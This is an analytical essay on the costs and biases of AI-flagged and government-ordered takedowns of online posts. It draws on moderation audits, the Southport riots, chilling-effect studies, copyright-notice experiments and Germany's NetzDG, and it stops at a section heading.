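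Reviewers can reduce this work by starting with the most widely seen posts. In the Twitter audit, two thirds of the hateful tweets received no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, and about 11 percent of the hateful tweets attracted 80 percent of the engagement. The researchers estimate that if the queue were sorted partly by engagement and three people reviewed each tweet, about 21,700 moderators could prevent 80 percent of the engagement with hate across the eight languages. With one reviewer per tweet, about 7,200 would be enough, but there would be no other reviewers to outvote a mistaken one.

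Rushed reviewers may also rely on the machine's label. The closest evidence comes from ordinary users. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that models state wrong answers with too much certainty in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and that people rely too much on such answers. Reviewers might grow more sceptical with practice, or less sceptical if most of the flags they see are right.

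An agency could test whether its reviewers approve whatever the software flags by putting false flags on posts it knows to be honest and counting how many of those flags they approve. Tonneau and colleagues used a similar check to catch annotators who overlooked hate. They slipped four known violations into every batch of 2,500 tweets and sent the batch back if the annotator missed any. Successful appeals give another estimate of reviewers' mistakes, though only of those that somebody contested.

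Meta's comparison between people and AI suggests that human reviewers may now make more mistakes than AI on some kinds of content. But "over 60 percent fewer mistakes" is a relative figure, which doesn't give the AI's actual error rate. If people were wrong one time in ten, the AI is wrong less than one time in 25, and if they were wrong one time in a hundred, less than one in 250. The test also concerned sexual solicitation, which a reviewer can usually judge from the post and the account, whereas judging whether a claim is true may require asking someone.

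Meta is still acting on its results. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company would cut back on the outside firms that supply its moderators. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reports that AI already does half of Meta's content review. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, gives the goal as more than 90 percent for certain formats by the end of the year. Meta says that people will still make the most complex and consequential decisions, including those on final appeals over disabled accounts.

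By contrast, Tonneau and colleagues expect moderation without human review to leave more hate online and remove more legitimate speech. Their evidence is public and covers a representative day, but it rests on tools that Meta wouldn't use. Meta's evidence concerns the systems it is deploying, but the company chose which results to publish. They could both be right if AI alone does well on impersonation and solicitation but badly on speech whose meaning depends on context, which includes disputed claims.

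Human review also protects some speakers better than others. Using staffing figures that X, formerly Twitter, reported in 2023, Tonneau and colleagues estimated that its moderators could meaningfully reduce exposure to hate in English, French and German but would achieve almost nothing in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Arabic would need at least ten times as many moderators as German for a similar result. Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, but they may still make more mistakes in some of those languages than in others. If a platform with few Arabic moderators acted on its software's flags, an Arabic speaker's post would be more likely than a French speaker's to be wrongly flagged, and less likely to reach a person who could read it.

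## What a wrong verdict costs, and who pays

An error rate counts every wrong flag equally, however much harm it does. If an agency wrongly removes both the comedian's joke about a charge for air and the nurse's post about the dialysis machines, each counts as one error. Losing the joke does its readers little harm, but without the nurse's post, a patient may travel to a ward that can't treat him. An agency could halve its errors and still do more harm than before if the remaining ones fell on posts like the nurse's.

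The party that a mistake hits first may also not be the one that ends up bearing the loss. For example, a shop hands sales tax to the government, but its customers pay much of it through higher prices. Under a takedown law, the platform faces penalties, but it can shift the loss to the speaker by deleting the post. If a court later orders the agency to compensate the speaker, taxpayers pay.

### The people around one removed post

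The nurse loses her online post and the readers it would have reached. A speaker who earns money from posts, as some users of X do, loses income too. The removal may also count against the account. Surya and Usmani's *Blocked, never told why* describes an Instagram user in Delhi, Raman Kumar, whose video about reserved seats for women was restricted. He got no clear reason, didn't learn who had ordered the restriction, and had no way to appeal. He now faces the threat of a ban, and if he is banned he would lose his followers and all his earlier posts.

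A speaker may also be arrested. After the 2024 Southport murders in England, police arrested a woman who had posted a false name for the suspect, then released her without charge, according to the BBC's *How a deleted LinkedIn post was weaponised and seen by millions*. She denied wrongdoing and said she had copied the name from another post, then deleted hers and apologised. A truth classifier would have been right to flag the name, but even a correct label can lead to an arrest that ends without a charge.

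The audience's loss is easier to overlook, because people don't know about a post they never saw. Dialysis patients typically need treatment several times a week. A family that read the nurse's post on Monday could have arranged treatment in the next town. Without it, they find out that the machines are down when they arrive at the ward. Their loss may well be greater than the nurse's, yet they can't complain about a removal because the post wasn't theirs. A "false" label can be worse than deletion, since it leads readers to believe that the machines are running. The state also loses, because the health department could have learned from the post that its register was out of date.

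A wrong removal costs the platform almost nothing, while leaving a post up can cost it a great deal, though the examples here come from copyright. Techdirt's *Our Comment On DMCA Takedowns* describes an internet company that won its case after years of litigation had already bankrupted it. Complying is expensive too. The law professor Tushnet told the US Senate that most online services don't need costly filtering technology and can't get it, and that requiring it would destroy small and medium-sized services.

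A wrong verdict mostly damages officials' reputations, and only when someone finds the mistake. The chief of West Midlands Police in England had to acknowledge that his force had relied on false information from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, in a report about its decision to ban Israeli football fans from a match. Full Fact's *Censorship, public safety and the limits of free speech* (2026) pointed out that a few phone calls could have settled the facts. That mistake came out because the ban was national news, but an official who wrongly removes one nurse's post will probably never hear about it.

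| Who | When a true or lawful post comes down | When a harmful falsehood stays up |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | The post, its readers, sometimes income, the account or liberty | Usually nothing |
| Audience | A true warning or a fair criticism | Money, health or safety, for those who believe it |
| People the post is about | Usually nothing | Reputation, threats, sometimes violence |
| Platform | One post's traffic | Lawsuits or fines, where the law allows them |
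| Official | Little, unless someone finds the mistake | Blame, if visible harm follows |
| Public purse | Legal costs and compensation, if the speaker sues and wins | Policing, health care and repairs |

Compensation can be large when an error affects many people, as wrongful findings of benefit fraud have shown. But few speakers will sue over a wrong verdict on a single post, so the government rarely pays and the speaker and her readers bear the loss.

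### Speech that people withhold

Removing the nurse's post may also silence people the software never flagged. A colleague who sees what happened may decide to keep quiet about a broken scanner. Measuring this chilling effect requires knowing what people would otherwise have said, so the evidence is thin and comes mostly from other areas of law.

*Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (Penney, 2017) reports a March 2014 survey that asked American internet users about hypothetical situations. In one, they received a legal notice about something they had posted. The notice was modelled on the takedown notices that copyright owners send under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Seventy-five percent said they would then be less likely to speak or write about certain topics online, and 72 percent said they would be less likely to share things they had made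 themselves.

Other scenarios are closer to the colleague's position. 76 percent said they would be more careful about what they said online if a friend had received the notice, and 62 percent said they would be less likely to speak on certain topics if the government were monitoring online activity. Monitoring software of the kind Karnataka has approved scans everybody's public posts, so it could discourage far more people from speaking than it flags.

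The 2017 article used 1,212 completed surveys. Penney (2019), in *Privacy and Legal Automation*, returned to the subject, and a summary by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society gives 1,296 respondents and the same percentages. Both accounts rely on people's predictions of their own behaviour, which people predict badly. News about surveillance by the US National Security Agency was also fresh in 2014. Being "more careful" isn't always a loss, because it could mean checking a rumour before sharing it. Penney also found signs that a law against online bullying might make women more willing to share, perhaps because they would expect less abuse.

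Matias, Mou and colleagues (2023), in *Do Automated Legal Threats Reduce Freedom of Expression Online?*, analysed 5.17 million tweets from 9,818 Twitter accounts that had received copyright notices from automated systems. On average, the accounts' daily number of tweets was rising before the notice and fell afterward. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society gives the reduction as 3.2 percent.

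That is observed behaviour, but only of people who received a notice, so it can't show what happened to their friends. The study also didn't examine what the missing tweets would have said. Some may have been pirated clips, which the law is supposed to discourage. But counting tweets can also hide a chilling effect, because a user who stops writing about a hospital and writes more about football can produce the same total.

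China's national security law for Hong Kong took effect on 30 June 2020, with broad offences covering "seditious" and "secessionist" speech. In *Self-Censorship Under Law*, Wang and Mayer (2022) compared tweets by 1,500 Hong Kong users with those of 1,500 others. Among the Hong Kong users, the share of tweets on politically sensitive topics was rising before the law, then declined steadily and never returned to its earlier level. The share on subjects like music and travel hardly changed, so people seem to have stayed on Twitter but dropped the politically sensitive subjects.

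Wang and Mayer also found that 34.1 percent of 2019 tweets from Hong Kong accounts that were still public had been deleted, against 15 percent in a random control group. The rate was 28.6 percent for New York and 33.9 percent for Taipei, so much of the gap may reflect how people in big cities use Twitter, though some Taiwanese users may also fear the law, since it covers speech abroad. The fall in sensitive topics could also have happened because the 2019 protests had pushed political discussion unusually high. Hong Kong's law carries prison sentences, so ordinary takedown orders would presumably have a smaller effect.

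### The case for speed

The case for removing posts quickly is strongest when people act on a falsehood before anyone can correct it. Someone who sends her savings to a fake investment scheme at noon gains little from a warning that evening. A viewer who stops his diabetes medicine and takes one from a fake advert instead may be in hospital before a fact-checker finishes. In such cases, a false negative harms people who had no part in the argument about free speech.

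Rumours can also lead to violence, as they did after a 17-year-old killed three girls at a children's dance class in Southport on 29 July 2024. About three hours after the attack, a local man wrote on LinkedIn that a migrant had done it. Only a few hundred people saw his post, and LinkedIn soon removed it under its policy on "harmful or false content". But within an hour of the post, someone had put a screenshot on X. A news website based in India called the claim "confirmed" and reached more than half a million views.

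At 16:49, five hours after the attack, an X account posted the screenshot with a false name for the suspect. Twenty minutes later, the leader of a small right-wing party reposted both and got 500,000 views. That evening the police said the suspect was born in Cardiff, and the next day they said the name was wrong. A group on the messaging app Telegram had called a protest for 20:00 on 30 July. The protest became a riot in which 39 police officers were hurt, according to GNET, a research network on extremism, and disorder spread to many other towns.

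A UK parliamentary committee reported that false or unfounded claims about the attacker had received 155 million impressions on X by 9 August. The platforms' own software helped spread the claims by showing the false name in X's "Trending in the UK" list and among TikTok's suggested searches.

The false name appeared on X about 27 hours before the protest. If X had removed the name and the screenshot on the first evening, it could have prevented many of the screenshot's three million views there, and perhaps some people would have stayed at home. Manzi and Rose (2025), in *What the UK riots taught us about social media failure*, argue that slow action by the platforms "may have significantly contributed" to the violence. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, goes further in *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder*. It describes the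 potential harm from a post in such an emergency as "near instant" and wants it to be possible to remove such posts immediately.

The inspectorate also found that the causes were complex. Its main reasons, listed in a response by the county's police and crime commissioner (Norfolk PCC, 2025), include social deprivation, austerity, decisions on migration and falling trust in the police. Removing posts would have changed none of these. We can only guess how many rioters it would have kept away, but even a modest reduction would have mattered a lot to the officers and to the Muslims and migrants whom the crowds threatened.

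At 16:49, hardly anyone outside the police could have known that the name was false. A well-designed classifier should have returned "not enough evidence", as it should for the nurse's post. To remove the name in time, X would have needed a rule against unverified accusations after an attack. Such a rule is defensible, but it would also remove early reports that turn out to be right.

Police knew the most, but the law limited what they could publish about a suspect who was under 18 and had not yet been tried. Another parliamentary committee found that this silence allowed false claims to spread. In 2025, after a car struck people at a parade in Liverpool, the same police force announced the suspect's ethnicity and nationality to prevent false claims. *Fuelling hate* describes that decision and reports that X still amplified false claims about the crash. Publishing facts early helps, but it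 doesn't replace action by platforms.

Platforms could also have stopped recommending the name without deleting it. TikTok told Parliament that it removed the name from suggested searches the evening it appeared and from search results the next day. But the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *From rumours to riots* found platforms amplifying such claims even after the police had said the name was false. Pausing recommendations does less damage than deletion if the accusation proves true, because the speaker's followers can still read it.

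### How much speed buys

*Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) measured how quickly people engaged with Facebook posts from 2,551 US news publishers and influencers around the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Ninety percent of all likes, comments and shares came within 30 hours of posting. In ordinary weeks, the removed posts came down after a median of 21 hours, which prevented only 21 percent of their predicted engagement. When Facebook began removing older posts six days after the attack, it prevented less than 1 percent.

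The researchers checked for missing posts once a day, so they will have overlooked many that Facebook removed within hours. They also couldn't tell Facebook's removals from publishers' own deletions. The 21 percent therefore probably underestimates what moderation achieved overall, but it gives a fair idea of what removing a post the next day can achieve.

In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a simulation to study the same question for illegal content. They took removal times that five large platforms reported to the European Union in 2024 and applied them to a model of about 10,000 accounts that follow one another and reshare posts. Removing illegal content within hours greatly reduced how often users saw it, but removing it after a couple of weeks, a typical delay on most of the platforms, made almost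 no difference. In the model, a removed message vanishes from every feed. Real removals probably work less well unless matching software finds the copies, since a copy can survive the deletion of the original, as the Southport screenshot did. Truong and colleagues also warn that faster removal may mean more false positives.

Evidence that removal reduces harm offline is rarer. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required platforms to remove obviously illegal content within 24 hours. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) cites research by Jiménez-Durán and colleagues that associated the law with fewer hateful posts and fewer hate crimes. This is serious evidence for takedown laws, but it concerns illegal hate, and the link between posts and crimes may be weaker or stronger for false statements.

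### Whether restoring a post repairs the damage

A platform can restore a wrongly removed post, whereas nobody can undo a riot, but this argument for quick removal assumes that somebody asks for the post back. In Penney's survey, 34 percent of respondents said they would contest a notice they believed was mistaken, 36 percent said they would not, and 30 percent didn't know. Of those who would not or didn't know, 81 percent mentioned the cost, 66 percent the time and 34 percent not knowing how. Women were less willing to contest than men. Respondents were imagining a legal dispute, so more people would presumably use an appeal button, if they were told about the removal.

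The post must also come back while people still want to read it. If the nurse's post draws readers for as short a time as the ones on Facebook, and the platform restores it after a week, it will miss nearly everyone who would have seen it. Seltzer's *DMCA and Chilling Effects On Free Speech* recounts that videos from John McCain's 2008 presidential campaign faced a wait of ten to fourteen business days with the election less than a month away. A delay does less harm to a lecture or a guide to applying for a pension, which can be as useful next month as today.

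Finally, restoration also has to repair the other damage. A platform can cancel a penalty on an account and may choose to pay back lost income, but it can't undo the patient's journey, and the colleague who went quiet may never learn that the nurse won. In Penney's survey, 70 percent said they would be unlikely to repost the material after a notice, though 15 percent said the notice would make them likely to.

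The argument works for material that keeps its value, if the speaker gets a notice and a quick answer. It fails for news, where officials are most tempted to use truth classifiers. News and false rumours are both short-lived, so by the second day it is mostly too late to repair the harm from suppressing a true report or leaving up a false rumour.

### Whether the state's own mistakes are worse

Critics of government removal often argue that a wrong removal is worse than a missed falsehood, because the state commits the first and only fails to prevent the second. That description of the state's role is mostly right, but it is less clear when the state has the facts and keeps quiet, or when its own agencies started the rumour. A government also remains responsible when it asks a platform to do the deleting.

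The moral half is that harm the state does counts for more than harm it allows. Many people reject that distinction, and a shopkeeper whose windows a mob has broken has little reason to care about it. The police also have a duty to protect him. But there is a practical reason to worry more about the state's mistakes, whether or not one accepts the distinction. The nurse's post was one way the public could learn that the health department had failed. When the state wrongly removes criticism of itself, it also makes its other mistakes harder to find and correct, which a fake medicine advert doesn't do.

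Even someone who accepts both halves needs a further step to conclude that officials should never order removals, namely that the extra weight always exceeds the harm on the other side. A simple calculation shows what the weight does instead. Let C be the cost of removing a post that turns out to be fine, and H the harm that removal would prevent if the post is false. Removal does more good than harm, on average, when the probability that the post is false exceeds

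break-even probability = C / (C + H)

If a wrong removal and a missed falsehood do equal harm, an official should be more than 50 percent sure that a post is false before removing it. If a wrong removal does nine times as much harm, she should be more than 90 percent sure, and if a missed falsehood does nine times as much harm, 10 percent is enough. Somebody who thinks the state's errors are worse should ask for a higher threshold, and a much higher one for posts about the government. The poor software from the earlier example wrongly flagged more than 18 posts for each one it flagged correctly, so automatically deleting the posts it flags would be justified only if a missed falsehood did over 18 times as much harm as a wrong removal.

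Timing also changes the answer. Suppose, using invented weights, that a false post would do ten units of harm if nobody stopped it, and that hiding a true one from all its readers does one unit. The account penalty and the fear add another unit, regardless of when the removal happens.

| Audience the removal still prevents | Harm prevented if false | Cost if the post is fine | Break-even probability |
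|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 10 | 2 | 17% |
| 21%, as in ordinary weeks on Facebook | 2.1 | 1.21 | 37% |
| 1%, as after the Capitol attack | 0.1 | 1.01 | 91% |

An official who acts at once can justify removal on fairly weak evidence if the harm would be large, but that is also when she has the least evidence and the fewest people to ask. After a week, she needs to be almost certain, and she has little reason to hurry. A milder measure, such as pausing recommendations, does less harm if the verdict is wrong, so it requires less certainty at any point.

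### Whether some people pay more

Many writers expect wrong removals to fall hardest on the opposition, minorities and small publishers. The measurements support parts of this. For opposition voices, most of the evidence consists of reports. Access Now, a digital rights group, said its helpline had heard of hundreds of copyright demands against Tanzanian activists on Twitter before an election. In India, the Software Freedom Law Centre found that most of the content taken down after a protest in May 2026 was political. The government says that most takedowns over two years targeted fraud, child abuse material and offences against women and children. Both claims could be true, and neither gives the share of removals that were wrong. Showing bias would require comparing similar posts for and against a government. Goldstein and colleagues cite a study that found no partisan bias in either direction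 in YouTube's moderation of comments, though those were a company's decisions rather than a state's.

The evidence on small publishers is somewhat better, and it also comes from copyright. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, a 2016 study by Jennifer Urban and colleagues, examined takedown requests that came mostly from individuals and small businesses. Seventy-two percent raised questions about their validity. More than half of the requests came from one woman, and without hers the questionable share was 36.8 percent. The requests often targeted social media, blogs and personal websites. This shows that small speakers receive many doubtful demands, but it doesn't show that they receive more than large speakers do.

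Penney (2019) concluded that the chilling effect of copyright notices probably harms women and poorer people more, and that telling people about their rights can reduce it. For linguistic minorities, the best evidence is that the software was far less accurate on Turkish tweets than on French ones.

Missed falsehoods also harm some groups more than others. The false name given for the Southport attacker was Muslim, and the UK charity Tell Mama estimated that anti-Muslim hate rose by 43 percent in 2024. The riots can't explain all of that increase, but British Muslims had good reason to want the rumour removed sooner.

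## Why platforms remove lawful posts under takedown laws

A platform that receives a mistaken order against the nurse's post has more reason to obey it than to contest it, even if the platform doesn't favour the government. Most evidence that platforms behave this way comes from copyright and hate speech, where people have been filing complaints under takedown laws for more than twenty years. Very little of it concerns false claims.

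### The argument and its weakest premise

The argument is short:

1. A platform that leaves unlawful content up after someone reports it risks a penalty.
2. A platform that removes lawful content risks very little.
3. Finding out whether the content is lawful costs money.
4. So a platform that is unsure removes the content.

Under American copyright law, a platform that ignores a valid notice can owe the copyright holder up to $150,000 for each work, while someone who sends an abusive notice owes only the losses that the victim can prove. A user whose lawful video is removed could in theory sue the platform, but the legal standard is so high that hardly anyone tries. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, by Urban and colleagues, draws on accounts from nearly three dozen online services and senders of notices. Most of the services said they removed content even when they doubted the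 claim, and four removed everything they were asked to. One service, which has a board for borderline notices, described each rejection as "betting the company".

Checking takedown requests takes a lot of labor because there are so many. Google's search service received fewer than 100 in 2009 and 345 million in 2014, according to Copyright Evidence's *Karaganis and Urban (2015)*. At one minute per request, reading the 2014 total would take nearly 2,000 people working eight hours a day, every day of the year. Smaller services receive far fewer requests, but a hard one can take a long time to review. One large service told Urban's team that as many as fifteen people might examine a difficult request.

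Keller, in *Internet Platforms*, adds that platforms can't be as tolerant as the people who might complain. A politician can choose to tolerate a rude joke, but once somebody has reported it, a platform that leaves it up takes a legal risk for a stranger.

The weakest premise is that platforms lose very little when they wrongly remove a post. Platforms need people to post, and people leave if their posts keep vanishing. Urban and colleagues found that services with loyal communities and a manageable number of notices were more willing to push back. When a notice looks mistaken, one of these services asks the sender to withdraw it, which sometimes works, but it removes the item if the sender insists. So the premise seems roughly right for one post by an unknown nurse, and much less so for a popular creator whose followers would notice.

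### When it pays to remove

The earlier break-even formula works here too, but to predict what a platform will do, we should count only the losses that the platform itself bears. Let F be the cost of a wrong removal, M the cost of missing an unlawful post, and p the probability that the post is unlawful. Removing the post costs (1 − p) × F on average, since the removal is a mistake only if the post is lawful. Leaving it up costs p × M. Removal is therefore cheaper when

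p > F / (F + M)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wrong removal does four units of harm and a missed post does one. The threshold for removal is then 4/5, or 0.80, so a moderator who thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the nurse's post is unlawful should leave it up. But the nurse and her readers bear most of the harm from a wrong removal. If the platform bears only a tenth of F, its threshold falls to 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, and the same moderator should delete the post.

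| Who decides, and what they stand to lose | F | M | Removes when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who bears all the losses | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| A platform that bears a tenth of F | 0.4 | 1 | 29% |
| The same platform, if the penalty is ten times higher | 0.4 | 10 | 4% |
| The same platform, if there is only a 1% chance of a penalty | 0.4 | 0.01 | 98% |

If a government raises the fine for leaving unlawful posts up and changes nothing else, platforms will remove more unlawful posts, but also more lawful ones. To reduce wrong removals, the government would have to make them more expensive for the platform, which is the idea behind proposals to make platforms pay for their mistakes.

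The platform also has less reason to check whether a post is lawful. Suppose a post has an even chance of being unlawful and a phone call would settle the matter. Without the call, someone who bears all the losses would leave the post up and expect to lose 0.5 units, while the platform would delete it and expect to lose only 0.2. If the call costs 0.3 units, it is worth making for the person who bears all the losses but not for the platform.

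Shifting the cost changes the outcome only for posts whose lawfulness is uncertain, in this example those with a 29 to 80 percent probability of being unlawful. A complete pirated film is almost certainly unlawful, so any sensible threshold gives the same result. Disputed claims of fact probably fall into the uncertain range more often than pirated films do, because a moderator can't inspect a hospital to check a claim about it. If so, a truth order should produce more wrong removals than a copyright notice with the same penalty. I know of no experiment that has tested this.

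### Officials and software sellers

The formula applies to anyone who can shift the harm of a wrong verdict onto somebody else, including the official who writes the order. M is large for her and F is small, because she risks blame for a harmful rumour but seldom hears about a wrong removal.

The way agencies count their work can lower F further. If an agency counts every removal as a success, an official gets the same credit for a wrong removal as for a right one. Europol, the European Union's police agency, has a unit that asks platforms to remove terrorist content. *Facts and Where to Find Them* (2020), a review of research on content removal, cites a 2016 report in which the unit had referred 9,787 items to 70 platforms, with a success rate above 90 percent, where success meant that the platform removed the item. The unit makes its requests under the platforms' own rules, so outsiders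 can't tell how many of the items were illegal.

Sometimes an official gains from a wrong removal. If the nurse's post embarrasses the minister, his staff benefit when it disappears, so F, the official's loss from a wrong removal, is negative. The official then gains by removing the post however likely it is to be true, even if he knows it is true. Knowingly removing a true post is misuse rather than error, but the same lack of consequences makes both easy.

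However, a court may overturn an order, newspapers may report it, and many officials care about getting things right. These pressures raise F, but only for cases that someone outside the agency can see.

A company that sells a truth classifier may lose its contract if the software misses a rumour that later gets wide attention. If reviewers have to read every flag, the company also has a reason to avoid wrong ones, because an agency that has to work through 50,000 useless flags will complain. If officials act on flags without reading them, they won't make that complaint, and the company has a strong reason to set a low threshold for flagging posts.

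Copyright offers a rough parallel, because many rights holders hire firms to find copies and send notices. Rights holders told Urban and colleagues that they worried about alienating fans, but the hired firms have less to lose. In one case, a service told a company that its contractor was aggressively targeting fans' work, and the company's headquarters promptly approved the work and withdrew the notice. The service found the right person to ask only because it had an unusually knowledgeable reviewer with time to spare.

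Sellers and users of filters may also exaggerate how well the filters work. Keller notes that platforms have reason to praise their filters, both to hold off regulation and because the same technology supports their advertising and their deals with rights holders.

The seller of a classifier, the official who acts on its verdict and the platform that receives the order may each rely on the others to catch mistakes. The seller may expect officials to discard bad flags, while the official expects the platform to object to bad orders and the platform assumes that the state has checked. An order is good evidence that a post is unlawful only if the official was fairly sure before issuing it.

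### Complaints that deserved to fail

Researchers have tested platforms by sending them complaints that a careful reader would reject. In 2003, a team at Oxford put part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* on one British and one American website. They complained to both hosting companies from a Hotmail address on behalf of an invented Mill foundation that supposedly owned the copyright. The British company removed the page within a day. The American company asked for a declaration of good faith, which US law requires, and the researchers stopped there.

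*The Multatuli Project* (Nas, 2004) describes a larger experiment by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom. The group gave ten Dutch internet providers a page containing an 1871 text by the novelist Multatuli. The page gave the date in its opening line and ended with a notice that the work was in the public domain. The group then wrote to the providers from a Hotmail account, posing as a legal adviser and claiming the copyright for a made-up society.

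Seven of the ten providers removed the text, one of them within three hours. Another sent the complainant its customer's home address, phone number and year of birth without being asked. Two providers had a proper procedure, with a questionnaire for complainants. The group gave a false address and the phone number of Rotterdam City Hall, and both providers then told the customer to take the page down within 48 hours.

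Of the three that left the text up, one doubted the complainant's identity and another never dealt with the complaint. Only the provider XS4ALL showed any sign of having read the page.

Seven in ten is probably higher than the rate in ordinary disputes, because the customer in the test never replied when a provider wrote to him. Nas expected most real customers to answer or take the page down themselves, and a provider that hears nothing has some reason to think its customer has no defence. But the evidence was on the page, and the test involved no difficult question of law. Providers have also become larger and more professional since 2004, so the figure is a poor guide to what a big platform would do now.

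The Indian experiment is more relevant to government orders because it covered many kinds of speech. For *Intermediary Liability in India*, Dara (2011) sent flawed takedown notices to seven prominent companies under rules that had just come into force. The rules gave companies 36 hours to act, which India has since cut to three, and prohibited "disparaging" or "grossly harmful" content without defining either term. Six of the seven companies removed more than they had to.

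Dara asked a news site to delete one reader comment about the campaign for a separate state of Telangana. The site deleted all 15 comments under the article. He asked a search engine to remove three gambling websites. Its lawyers replied that the rules didn't apply to search engines, but the company removed the sites and their thousands of pages anyway. One of the three only published papers on the mathematics of gambling. At another news site, Dara objected to a reader's comment on legalising gambling and to an article by the site's own staff. The site defended the article as a legitimate view on a public issue, but deleted the comment and seven others below it.

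The difference between the article and the comments fits the formula. The news site had paid for the article and would lose by removing it, so F was high enough to justify a lawyer's time. A reader's comment was worth almost nothing to the site. The one company that refused outright was a shopping portal, which Dara had asked to stop selling a brand of nappies because they could cause a rash. Its lawyers called the notice frivolous and threatened to sue. The portal had its own sales to protect, which a platform would not have if it received an order against a stranger's post, such as the nurse's.

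Dara's count of six may overstate the problem. One of the companies had rejected his notice, and its search results may have changed only because it rented its search engine from another company in the sample. Two of the three gambling sites may also have been breaking Indian law, so removing them may have been partly justified. A private complainant like Dara would have less power today because, as Keller explains in *Filtering out free speech*, India's Supreme Court ruled in *Shreya Singhal* in 2015 that courts and government agencies, rather than companies, should decide which speech is unlawful. But a government order carries a more credible threat than his letters did, and Tech Policy Press' *How X's Failed Legal Challenge Reshapes Free Speech and State Power* argues that the Sahyog portal pushes platforms into over-removal in the same way.

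### How many real notices are wrong

These experiments measure how platforms respond to bad complaints. How much lawful speech platforms remove also depends on how many complaints are bad. If every complaint were correct, a platform could comply with all of them without review and remove no lawful posts.

Urban and colleagues drew a random sample of more than 1,800 takedown requests from 108 million sent over six months in 2013. Nearly all were generated by software and sent to Google's web search. Of the sampled requests, 28.4 percent raised questions about their validity. About one in 25 targeted a page that had nothing to do with the work in question. One sent on behalf of the singer Usher targeted a film of Edgar Allan Poe's *The Fall of the House of Usher*. About one in 14 raised a question of fair use, the American rule that allows some copying for purposes such as criticism or parody.

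A questionable request isn't always a wrong one, and Google refuses some requests, so the share of wrong removals must be lower than 28.4 percent. When the reviewers couldn't tell, they gave the sender the benefit of the doubt, which lowers the figure. Critics have objected to the study, including in a University of Akron blog post that called it overblown and its data incomplete. The researchers acknowledge that the data come almost entirely from one company. Google helped fund the work but, according to the researchers, had no say in the results.

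The best evidence that notices are usually right comes from Israel. Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren studied requests to Google about 9,890 Israeli web addresses, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. Among the genuine copyright requests, at least 88 percent identified clear infringements and only 5 percent were probably wrong. The researchers couldn't be sure about the rest.

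Under the hypothetical numbers above, someone who bore all the losses would remove any post that was more than 80 percent likely to be unlawful. That person could comply with these Israeli copyright notices without reading them. A company that does the same isn't necessarily being cowardly, because it may know that the notices are reliable.

In the Israeli study, 66 percent of the requests weren't about copyright. Most of these came from one person who used a copyright form to complain about damage to reputation. Only about three in ten of all the requests were clearly valid copyright claims. A company that trusted every request because genuine copyright claims are usually right would mostly have acted on requests that weren't about copyright.

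Erickson and Kretschmer (2019), in *Empirical Approaches to Intermediary Liability*, reviewed twenty years of studies on copyright notices and concluded that the potential for abuse is real but probably overstated. Rights holders pay for enforcement, so they mostly pursue plain piracy and tolerate much of what ordinary users do with their work. The Stanford list of studies includes a similar warning that most research on over-removal concerns copyright and that many of the researchers wanted to protect free expression. People harmed by unlawful content have published far less about the notices that platforms ignore.

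The review's reasoning is harder to apply to governments. A film studio pays for each notice and gains little by attacking a fan's video, so it has a reason to be selective. An agency with a truth classifier can produce flags at almost no cost, and an official may care more about a small critic than a studio would. Whether a platform could safely obey truth orders without reading them depends on what share of the orders are right. The Israeli researchers could measure that share for copyright notices because Google had given the notices to Lumen, a public archive. No comparable archive covers most government orders.

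### What Germany's law did

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, the NetzDG, provides the largest test of the argument outside copyright. It took effect in October 2017 and applied to social networks with more than two million registered users in the country. Besides the 24-hour deadline for obviously unlawful content, it set a seven-day deadline for other unlawful content, according to Human x AI Europe, a conference organiser. The maximum fine was €50 million. The European Union's Digital Services Act has since replaced the law.

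The fine applied to systematic failure rather than to a single missed post, so M for any one post was far below €50 million. The government also used its powers sparingly in at least one prominent case. In July 2019 the Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for incomplete reporting about complaints, not for leaving unlawful posts online.

Critics found mistakes almost immediately. Keller reports that Twitter suspended a satirical magazine for mocking a politician, and Facebook removed a photo of a bikini top draped over a road sign for speed bumps. To learn whether the law caused many of these mistakes, we would need to know how often platforms made them before the law.

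The platforms' own reports suggest that they don't simply remove whatever users report. In the second half of 2018, people reported more than 250,000 items to YouTube under the law, and YouTube removed 54,644, less than 22 percent, according to *Facts and Where to Find Them*. If YouTube had deleted everything doubtful, it would presumably have removed more, unless most of the complaints were plainly baseless. We can't tell whether they were, because the reports give totals and not the posts.

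Facebook received only 500 complaints about 1,048 items in the same period, probably because its complaint form was harder to find. The number of complaints under a takedown law can therefore depend on how easy it is to complain. Facebook also removed millions of items worldwide under its own rules.

The German government commissioned an evaluation from the law professor Martin Eifert, who delivered it in 2020. His team called the charge of systematic "overblocking" (over-removal) mere speculation unless someone fully reviewed the content that platforms had removed. In its own report that September, the federal government also saw no signs of overblocking (Bundesregierung, 2020). Both positions appear in a list of questions that the FDP, a liberal party then in opposition, put to the government (FDP, 2021).

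Eifert's team said, fairly, that nobody had the evidence to decide. The government's "no signs" is a stronger claim, and it is less reassuring if nobody had looked where the signs would be. According to a Bundestag paper, the same evaluation also found a serious gap in the law and said that the means of reviewing and restoring wrongly deleted content urgently needed improvement. If users can't easily contest a removal, few contested removals will appear in the statistics.

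The FDP also drew on an independent study by Liesching, which developed its own criteria for overblocking and applied them to the available reports. The results of such studies depend heavily on the criteria. Suppose Facebook deletes a lawful insult because its own rules prohibit insults. This counts as overblocking if the term covers any removal of lawful content, but if it covers only removals caused by the law, there must be proof that Facebook would otherwise have left the insult up.

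### Were the deleted comments lawful?

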